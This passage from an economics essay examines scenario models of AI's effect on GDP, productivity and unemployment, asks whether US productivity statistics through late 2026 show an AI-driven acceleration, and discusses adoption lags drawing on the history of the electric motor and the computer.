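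Most of the growth comes late, so the averages are lower. The paper's GDP levels imply average growth of roughly 2.3, 3.7 and 7.9 percent a year from 2025 through 2029 in the three scenarios. The middle figure is above the 3.3 percent a year that the Forecasting Research Institute's median economist expected under rapid AI progress.

GDP rises more than TFP in every scenario because firms add capital to supply the machines that automated work needs. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent above the no-AI path. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, or some $65 trillion. Korinek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that computing capacity attracts money from around the world and takes only a year or two to build, though they concede that the increase in capital exceeds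 what five years of saving at historical rates would supply. When they make capital a third as responsive, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 percent to 21 percent, which seems more plausible but is still very large.

Unemployment is even more sensitive to a single assumption, how quickly pay adjusts. When AI reduces the demand for office workers, either their pay falls or some of them lose their jobs. The paper assumes that each year pay closes half the gap between its current level and the level at which firms would employ everyone. If pay instead adjusted at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1 percent, below its normal level, but office workers' pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay took seven years to close half the gap, unemployment would be 15.2 percent. A normal unemployment rate in 2030 would therefore not rule out the extreme scenario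 unless office workers' pay had held up too.

### What the figures could show by the start of 2028

Korinek and colleagues report that almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. This is partly because *m* and *d* start from the same values in every scenario and follow logistic curves, which rise slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near a ceiling. On such a curve, the odds (the share already reached divided by the share still to go) grow by a constant factor each year.

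For example, diffusion *d* in the substantial scenario is 0.10 in mid-2026, so the odds are 0.10 to 0.90, or one to nine. By the start of 2030 they are 0.40 to 0.60, six times as high. The start of 2028 is 18 months into this 42-month period, so by then the odds have grown by a factor of 6^(18/42), or about 2.16, which makes *d* 19 percent. The same method puts *m* at 20 percent. The gain *a* rises in a straight line and has reached 0.39, so the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.19 × 0.39, or about 0.9 percent.

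Doing this for each scenario, and putting the same inputs through the paper's equations for output per worker, gives the following picture.

| At the start of 2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI performs | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| TFP relative to the no-AI path | +0.4% | +0.9% | +2.7% |
| TFP growth per year since mid-2026 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth per year since mid-2026 | 1.8–1.9% | 2.0–2.8% | 2.7–5.9% |

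Without AI, TFP would grow by 1 percent a year and labor productivity by about 1.7 percent. The low end of each labor productivity range applies if AI brings no extra investment, and the high end applies if capital responds as strongly as the paper assumes. On the extreme path, that response would require total investment in the economy to roughly double immediately, so the true figure would probably be closer to the low end. All the labor productivity figures leave out the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs.

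The timing result holds up, although "almost all" is a little strong. Under the formula, the TFP gap between the extreme and modest scenarios is 2.3 points at the start of 2028 and 13.7 points at the start of 2030, so about a sixth of the 2030 gap has opened by the start of 2028. The share is a fifth for the gap between the substantial and modest scenarios.

Nobody could use TFP to tell the modest and substantial scenarios apart by early 2028, because they differ by 0.3 percentage points of annual growth, less than the ordinary noise in the series. Labor productivity would help only if investment had boomed, and then the investment figures would be better evidence. The extreme scenario might be distinguishable, since 18 months of productivity growth at 5 percent would be hard to explain any other way, though growth of 2.7 percent would look like a couple of good years.

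The scenarios become easier to tell apart in 2028, when TFP would grow by about 1.1 percent in the modest scenario, 1.9 percent in the substantial one and 5 percent in the extreme one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics should publish that year's figure in spring 2029. An observer could then recognize the extreme scenario with some confidence, but recognizing either of the other two might take another year.

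These projections assume smooth curves. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to do all white-collar work within about a year, which would push *m* to its ceiling by the end of 2027. In the extreme scenario, *m* is 0.29 at that point, less than half the ceiling. If the project is right about capability, the scenarios could separate earlier than the paper suggests, but only if firms adopt the new abilities quickly.

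### AGI that firms use for a fifth of cognitive work

None of the three scenarios quite reaches AGI, because even in the extreme one AI can't do a fifth of cognitive work in 2030. To represent AI that can do all cognitive work, *m* has to be 0.624. That is slightly too high, because the cognitive group includes nurses and teachers, who do some of their work with their hands or in person.

Suppose such AI exists by 2030 but firms use it for only a fifth of the work it can do. It then performs

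0.624 × 0.20 ≈ 0.125,

or about 12 percent of the economy's tasks. That is almost exactly the share in the substantial scenario, where AI can do less than half as much but firms use it twice as widely. With the same gain per task, 0.45, TFP rises by 3.4 percent with AGI and 3.2 percent without it. No productivity statistic could detect the difference.

This is because *m* and *d* enter the model only as a product. Future data may, as Korinek and colleagues hope, "tell us which scenario we are in" economically, but they would not show how capable the AI behind that outcome was. If the economy resembled the substantial scenario, the data would be about as likely under AGI with slow diffusion as under weaker AI with faster diffusion. Distinguishing the two would require direct measurements, such as tests of what AI can do and surveys of how much people use it.

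*d* is an average over everything AI can do, including tasks it has only just learned, so a fifth is less pessimistic than it may sound. AI now performs 1.4 percent of all tasks, by the paper's estimate. If all cognitive work came within its reach overnight, *d* would drop from 10 percent to about 2 percent, because nobody would yet be using AI for the new tasks. Reaching a fifth would then take a ninefold increase in use. If Hassabis is right about the date, firms would have little more than a year between AGI's arrival and the start of 2030, and possibly only a month or two. They could achieve much of the increase with weaker AI before AGI arrives, but that part would happen without AGI as well.

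The resemblance weakens if AGI also does each task much better. With the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80, the TFP gain is 6.0 percent, nearly double. If AGI also replaced workers as often as in the extreme scenario and created no new tasks for them, cognitive employment would be about 8 percent below the no-AI path once workers had moved, compared with 5 percent under the substantial scenario's inputs. Employment data might therefore provide information that TFP data could not. Neither figure would be enough to identify AGI, though. Weaker AI with *m* of 0.40, *d* of 0.50 and *a* of 0.50 gives the same 6.0 percent TFP gain.

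The American public seems to expect something close to this combination of high capability and limited use. For the paper, a polling company asked 10,980 adults in August when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of them by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. The model projects from the typical answers that GDP would be 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment would be 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment, so this shows only that believing in very capable AI is compatible with expecting an economy still within familiar bounds.

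### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is robots. Its AI never does physical work, so people continue to do construction, cooking and care, and their wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario because such labor becomes scarce. The projections end in 2030 largely for this reason. Before then the omission may not matter much, since even a company with excellent robot software would still have to build robots in very large numbers.

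Weak demand could matter sooner, because people who lose their jobs spend less, and businesses that depended on their spending may then lay off workers too. Korinek and colleagues leave out this spiral, along with recessions and financial crises, so mass displacement could produce more unemployment than they calculate. They also leave out the extra demand from building data centers, which works in the other direction and is already happening.

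The model also treats all cognitive workers as interchangeable, with no ages or career stages, so it cannot show job losses that fall mainly on beginners. Under the earlier invented figure of one worker in ten in an entry-level white-collar job, losing half of those jobs would cut cognitive employment by about 8 percent. That is twice the fall in the substantial scenario but well under half the fall in the extreme one. Junior hiring could therefore collapse in an economy whose totals looked much closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one, provided that employers kept their experienced staff.

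Insiders would object most to the model's omission of AI's direct effect on research. In the model, AI speeds up discovery only by making the economy richer. Research receives a set share of GDP, so 5 percent more GDP means 5 percent more research, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues say that this is probably a lower bound. They account for AI's help in improving AI only through the inputs, which they set by hand. Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so someone who expects that soon should give the scenario more weight than the model's mechanics suggest. Some reviewers thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

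### Models in which growth can explode

Epoch AI's GATE model includes some of the feedback that is missing from Anthropic's. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. This allows AI to do more kinds of work and more copies of it to run at once. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more computing power. Factories can make chips for millions of "digital workers" as fast as money and materials allow, whereas human workers take two decades to raise and train.

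When Potlogea and Ho (2025) run the model with their default settings in *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. When they add three factors that slow growth, including uncertain investors and displaced workers who never find other work, output still grows by 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation.

Tasks hold each other back about as much in GATE as in Anthropic's model, so the difference must come mostly from something else, and diffusion probably explains much of it. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE includes no explicit delay while firms work out how to use new AI abilities. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI can also affect 30 percent of tasks, but firms use it for only 40 percent of that work, and growth is 5.4 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of tasks and growth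 is 15.4 percent, much closer to GATE's result.

GATE is a poor guide to dates. Its default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a $500 billion commitment was considered huge. They take this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, but it may equally mean that investors know about obstacles missing from the model, as they admit. Ordinary growth in 2027 would refute the default settings but would be weak evidence against insider timelines, since hardly any insider expects 23 percent growth that year.

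Automating research can create a stronger kind of feedback. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this feedback makes growth accelerate without limit. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but automated research can overcome this if each advance speeds up research in other fields and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, when growth in the equations becomes infinite. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and Anthropic's, so the modest research effect in the Anthropic scenarios reflects a choice of model more than a settled view.

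Economists disagree about how far this mechanism would go. Trammell and Korinek's literature review concludes that automating all production would sharply raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. Production includes physical work, so automating all of it would require robots. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the common assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, since a million AI researchers may not find a million useful things to do at once. It still concludes that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but later.

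*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is now and whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By its calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Reports from engineers suggest the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. The calculation is rough, and it predates METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That speed-up does not show the threshold has been passed, because Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

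Crossing the threshold would not necessarily affect GDP by 2030. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and the narrow abilities could improve quickly without the broad ones. The fastest growth could also come after 2030. If AI fully automated software research at the end of 2027, the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation would run to the end of 2033, and growth in such models is fastest just before the end.

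## What US productivity figures show and how much noise they contain

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but far more slowly than in models of explosive growth. The newest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), released on December 8, 2026, cover nonfarm business, about three-quarters of the economy. *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026) estimates that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6 percent. The revision followed an upgrade to GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026).

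Annualized rates make a single quarter's change look large. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent between the second and third quarters, or 4.9 percent at an annual rate, but was up 2.4 percent from a year earlier. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019) but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The recent pace looks fast mainly because the 2010s were slow. BLS's March revision put 2025 growth at 2.1 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), down from 3.0 percent in 2024.

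The labor share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Large-scale automation would lower the share, so the record could be an early sign of it. However, the share depends partly on the same volatile productivity figure, and it will rise a little if BLS later revises third-quarter productivity down. Inflation can also lower the share, with or without AI, because pay often lags behind prices when inflation is high. Hourly compensation rose 4.2 percent over the year but only 0.7 percent after inflation, while productivity rose 2.4 percent.

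### What makes output per hour rise

BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) for the whole economy grew 0.8 percent in 2025, the latest year available, down from 1.5 percent in 2024. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a BLS announcement that Targeted News Service carried in November. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, according to BLS's *Productivity* page. These counts weight small and large industries equally, but the 2025 count is hard to reconcile with a technology that already makes most of the economy more efficient.

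TFP is one of three parts of labor productivity growth:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + effect of changes in the workforce

For 2025, BLS attributes 0.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth to total factor productivity, 0.9 to capital and 0.4 to changes in the workforce. These add up to 2.1 rather than the reported 2.2 because of rounding. The workforce contribution covers shifts in age, education and sex, since experienced or better-educated workers tend to produce more per hour.

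| Average growth per year | Labor productivity | TFP | Capital and workforce, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.4 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.4 |

A boom in data centers can raise labor productivity without raising TFP. Suppose that capital accounts for 40 percent of costs, and that new data centers increase the country's capital by 5 percent while hours stay the same. If the new servers earn a normal return, output rises by 0.4 × 5, or 2 percent, and so does output per hour. In growth accounting, statisticians calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contribution of capital, which is also 2 percent, so TFP growth is zero. Economists call this increase in equipment per worker "capital deepening."

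GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's commentary, argues that building data centers raises output per hour even if nobody works any better, because the spending counts as output immediately and takes relatively little labor. This is probably true to some extent, but a large part of the money goes on imported chips and servers, which add nothing to American GDP. The Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

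The official capital figures also show less of a boom than headlines about data centers might suggest. BLS's measure of capital grew 2.7 percent in 2025, in line with the previous four years, and capital contributed slightly less to labor productivity than in 2024. New data centers are still a small part of the country's total stock of buildings, machines and software. The 2025 estimate is also preliminary. BLS based it on six broad asset types instead of the usual 90, so it may have missed some of the growth in computing equipment.

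If firms hired fewer beginners, for whatever reason, the average worker would be more experienced, which would slightly raise labor productivity through the workforce term. BLS notes that workforce quality tends to increase in recessions, when younger and less-educated workers are more likely to lose their jobs. Weak junior hiring and stronger productivity are therefore not independent evidence for AI.

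### Revisions to recent quarters

The 2026 figures have been confusing. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that productivity growth had barely changed in recent years by many measures, while GSFM put it at 2.9 percent over the past year. In August, the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* suggested that growth was tapering off, but growth in the next quarter was the fastest in six years.

BLS has revised its first estimates for at least three of the past four quarters by about a point.

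| Quarter | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The table leaves out the first quarter of 2026. The August figure comes from that month's release of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). BLS has revised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 both up and down. In March, CME Group's US economic calendar showed a revision from 4.9 to 5.2 percent, but BLS must since have cut the figure to below 4.9, or the latest quarter would not be the fastest since 2020. These revisions are large because the figures are annual rates, so an error of 0.3 percent in one quarter's output changes the rate by 1.2 points.

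Hours are uncertain too. Each year BLS adjusts its survey of employers to match the fuller records of state unemployment insurance. In March 2026 the adjustment lowered its count of hours worked, with the largest changes in 2024 and 2025 (BLS 2026). Fewer hours for the same output means higher productivity. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*, from The Productivity Institute, notes that many employers may include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give the survey but leave them out of insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. If so, the adjustment removes people who are still working and overstates recent productivity growth, though nobody seems to know by how much.

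### How long an acceleration takes to detect

Even perfectly measured productivity would vary from year to year, as recessions, the weather and chance affect output and hours. Suppose annual growth varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a round number that roughly fits the past two decades. The average of *n* years is less noisy than one year, and its standard error is

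1.5 ÷ √*n*

By the usual rule of thumb, a change is distinguishable from chance once it is at least twice the standard error. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (2 × 1.5 ÷ acceleration)²

At that point, noise will still keep the measured average below the threshold, and so prevent detection, about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the 2 in the formula has to be about 2.84.

| Lasting acceleration, per year | Roughly comparable to | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80 percent chance |
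|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | Extra GDP growth in Anthropic's modest scenario by 2030 | 56 | 113 |
| 1.5 points | The boom of 1995–2004, compared with the 2010s | 4 | 8 |
| 5 points | The low end of what some AI enthusiasts expect | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The four years in the middle row depend on the assumed noise. A standard deviation of 1 point would reduce them to about two, and 2 points would increase them to seven. The table also assumes that the old growth rate is known exactly. If the old rate is the average for the 12 years from 2007 to 2019, it has a standard error of about 0.43 points. The four years then become six, and no number of years would be enough to detect an acceleration of 0.4 points. But productivity often jumps when firms lay off workers in a recession and falls back afterward. These swings partly cancel out, so averages over a full business cycle are more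 reliable than the formula implies.

The recent rise is well within the noise by this standard. Productivity growth has averaged about 2.2 percent for four years, up from 1.5 percent, but the standard error of a four-year average is 0.75 points, slightly more than the increase. The past year's 2.4 percent is somewhat above Anthropic's modest scenario and fits the substantial one, but it is even less informative because an error of 1.5 points in either direction would be unremarkable.

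More sophisticated methods do a little better. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth, and calculates the probability of being in a fast one. With data through 2025, the probability was about 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP.

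The San Francisco Fed economists then tested how quickly their model would have recognized the computer and internet boom. Labor productivity began to pull away from TFP in mid-1996, much as it has recently. When they gave the model data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, but neither showed that a lasting boom had begun, even though the boom, which lasted about nine years, was already two or three years old. Economists at the time would have found it even harder to recognize, because they had only the unrevised figures.

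Economists also took years to recognize the slowdown of the mid-2000s. Productivity growth weakened around 2005, but the financial crisis obscured the trend. Productivity rose strongly in 2009 and 2010, when firms cut hours faster than output fell. Economists agreed that the slowdown had begun before the crisis only after several more weak years.

An effect the size of the internet boom, starting in 2027, could thus easily remain in doubt until after 2030. But if the 10 percent annual GDP growth Amodei described began in January 2028, the annual productivity figure in early 2029 would be hard to mistake for anything else. No such jump has happened, so the current dispute is about whether AI accounts for some of a much smaller increase.

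### How much of the recent rise comes from AI

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the evidence in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. He dates the faster productivity growth from mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. He concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. Job changes and business formation had increased as the pandemic eased, and their timing fits better. Output per hour could rise for several years as people move to more productive firms and new firms use better methods.

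AI could still have taken over later as a cause of the acceleration. Syverson thinks this is plausible, and more so the longer the acceleration lasts, because AI investment and use have both grown quickly. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues that a "harvest phase" has already begun. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, consider AI's effect on national productivity small so far and attribute most of the pickup to earlier causes, though they expect large effects eventually.

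Growth accounting also gives AI a limited role. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, compares the 2010s with the period from 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution of capital to productivity growth tripled, from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the contribution of workforce quality doubled to 0.4. TFP improved only modestly. Sytsma says this pattern is typical of a major technology's early years but doesn't show that AI was the cause.

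Part of the increase in capital deepening may reflect slower hiring. Capital per hour rises when firms buy more equipment, or when they buy the same amount and hours stop growing. In the 2010s, hours grew as people returned to work after the recession. BLS reports that hours fell 0.1 percent in 2024 and rose only 0.4 percent in 2025.

Li (2026), in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, extended the comparison to mid-2026. Labor productivity had grown 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2023. More investment and heavier use of existing capacity together accounted for 1.3 points of that growth, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022. TFP grew 0.7 percent a year, barely above the 0.5 percent rate of the earlier period and far below the 2 percent rate of the internet boom.

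These results agree partly because they share a source. Sytsma, Li and the San Francisco Fed's regime model all use economist John Fernald's TFP series, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Without the adjustment, a factory that adds a night shift to meet demand can appear to have become more efficient. BLS makes no such adjustment, and in its figures TFP grew 0.4 points a year faster after 2019 than in the previous cycle, which is more than half of the total acceleration. Fernald's method is better suited to finding the effects of technology, but it estimates capacity use indirectly, and the skeptical case depends heavily on that one adjustment.

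Some industries use AI much more than others, so comparing them is another way to look for its effects. Syverson compared each sector's AI adoption with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which uses little AI but has become much more productive. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is statistically risky. The later period also includes three years before ChatGPT, so the test could not isolate generative AI's effect even if the correlation were strong.

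Li found that among the four sectors with the highest AI adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services now contribute noticeably more to national growth than before the pandemic. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three levels of AI exposure and found that productivity grew faster at the high level, but that all three trends had been fairly steady for years. Because exposed industries were already improving faster before generative AI, the gap between them and the others would have to widen to suggest that AI is having an effect.

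Productivity growth may have begun to accelerate in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), the sector's output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent since 2010. Information employs only 1.8 percent of American workers but produces roughly a twentieth of GDP, so six extra points of growth there would add about 0.3 points nationally, a substantial part of the recent acceleration if it lasted.

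However, the figure has at least two explanations besides AI tools. The sector includes data centers, which produce a lot with few people, so much of the gain could be capital deepening. The figure also measures output per worker over a single year in a volatile sector. In 2025, productivity rose 12.9 percent at software publishers and fell 10.8 percent at wired telecommunications carriers, both part of the information sector, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Productivity also rose 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail, where better logistics seem at least as likely a cause as chatbots.

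The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis used a statistical model to look for its effects indirectly (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). In the main model, AI was associated with higher productivity and less use of other inputs. It was also associated with a shift toward younger and less-educated workers, the opposite of what a collapse in entry-level work would produce. Highfill and Samuels present these results as early estimates.

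Companies are also fairly positive about AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the gains they perceived exceeded those in their companies' own numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, though this may reflect what investors want to hear as much as any actual gains.

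The gains that executives reported in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and much less from cost cutting. This complicates a popular explanation for the missing productivity boom, which Messer (2026) gives in the commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*: the data won't show a boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. If the executives are right, companies have already started to build, and the gains are still too small to see in the data.

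Controlled experiments have found much larger gains on individual tasks. In one experiment Sytsma describes, an AI assistant helped customer service agents resolve 14 percent more problems an hour. But faster work on one task may only create a queue at the next. A programmer who writes code in half the time still has to wait for someone to review it. Imas adds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well, which many employers don't do.

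A rough calculation suggests that AI use could explain about a tenth of the acceleration in US productivity. Growth has been 0.7 points a year faster for four years, which has made productivity about 2.8 percent higher than it would have been. Anthropic's economists estimate that AI performs about 1.4 percent of all tasks, with a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on each. Their formula then gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since AI came into use. If AI assists with 5.7 percent of tasks, as Todd estimates, and the gain per task is the same, the total is 1.0 to 1.5 percent, or between a third and a half of the acceleration. That is probably too high, since light assistance saves less time. Neither estimate includes the effect of building data centers.

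Output per hour in the euro area and Britain barely grew between 2019 and 2024, although workers there could use the same chatbots as Americans. This suggests that much of the American improvement came from something other than AI, such as faster job changes and business formation. AI may still have contributed, because American firms may have adopted it sooner or used it more effectively.

### Benefits that GDP misses

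Some of AI's benefits would never appear in these statistics. GDP mainly counts what people pay for, and many people use chatbots for free. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a lease may be better off than if she had paid a lawyer, but GDP is lower by the lawyer's fee. Sytsma mentions a similar problem with product quality. When statisticians miss an improvement in a product, they treat too much of its price as inflation and record too little growth in output.

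The value of free chatbots is probably too small to change the overall conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 million Americans would each pay $30 a month to keep theirs. That is worth $54 billion a year, less than 0.2 percent of GDP. If all of it had appeared over the past four years, it would have added less than 0.05 points to annual growth. A value ten times as large would add almost half a point, which is enough to affect the debate over the recent acceleration but far too little to mean that growth was really 10 percent a year.

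Mismeasurement inside firms could be a bigger problem. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, which can go wrong when prices fall. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, halves its fee and writes as many contracts as before, its revenue from contracts falls by half. If the price index misses the lower fee, the statistics will show half as much output from half as many hours, and no gain in productivity. Statisticians also find output hardest to measure in the legal, financial and consulting work that AI can do, so the official figures could understate AI's effects for years.

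## Adoption lags and the productivity J-curve

Defenders of insider timelines can respond to unremarkable productivity figures by pointing out that major technologies have always taken years to affect the economy. The delay has three causes. Many firms put off using a new technology, and those that do use it need more time to reorganize their work around it. During that reorganization, GDP undercounts their output because it leaves out much of the value they create by retraining staff or redesigning processes.

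Late adoption and slow reorganization delay the gains themselves, so the economy benefits little from the technology until those delays end. With undercounting, the gains already exist but don't appear in the statistics. The three explanations are hard to combine, because if few firms use AI seriously, firms are probably not also making a huge uncounted investment in it.

### Electric motors and computers

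The best-known case of slow reorganization is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machines in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had working steam engines and little reason to scrap them. Those who switched often gained little at first, because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories.

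Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that national productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The growth rate doubled in 1915 and stayed high for ten years. Steam had taken nearly 50 years to show up in the statistics. Computers followed the same pattern, with some 25 years of slow growth before a boom. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the boom began about eight years later.

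Three cases are a weak basis for forecasting a fourth, and the length of each lag depends on when the count starts. A 25-year lag for AI would end in 2047 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in 2037 if counted from 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognizing images. Either way, productivity in 2030 could look ordinary even if Hassabis is right about AGI.

### How many firms and workers use AI

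The Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent used it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure by more than half. On the broader question, adoption rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

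The questionnaire has since changed again. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), a White House order has made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two results with the new wording, 24.2 and 25.0 percent, are close to the old ones, so the new name probably hasn't confused many people.

If adoption keeps rising in a straight line, about 51 percent of firms will use AI by the start of 2030. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds of adoption growing at the past year's rate, about 62 percent will. In either case, AI will have reached half of American firms within roughly seven years of ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's power station to supply half of factory power.

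Other measures are higher. Most American firms are very small, and Willison's chart shows that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure comes from the spending records of customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, and these firms may be keener on new software than the average firm. It also misses free tools and AI built into other software, so it could be too high or too low.

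Workers often start using AI before their employers adopt it. A Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), draws on three surveys of different kinds of respondents. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*, roughly 30 percent of firms in finance and 33 percent in professional services had adopted AI, but more than 60 percent of workers in each sector reported using generative AI. Part of the gap exists because large firms employ many of those workers. The rest probably comes from people using chatbots on their own initiative, in jobs that nobody has redesigned.

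Most people who use AI at work use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than half a point a year.

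The light use suggests that most firms have yet to reorganize or have only just begun. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that the wider shake-out tends to come in a recession, when managers have to cut costs anyway. If so, when firms reorganize could depend as much on the timing of the next downturn as on the release of the next model.

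### Whether diffusion takes decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish AI research, product development and adoption, and say each has its own speed limit. Adoption can go only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can change, and better models do little to speed that up. Regulation and liability slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

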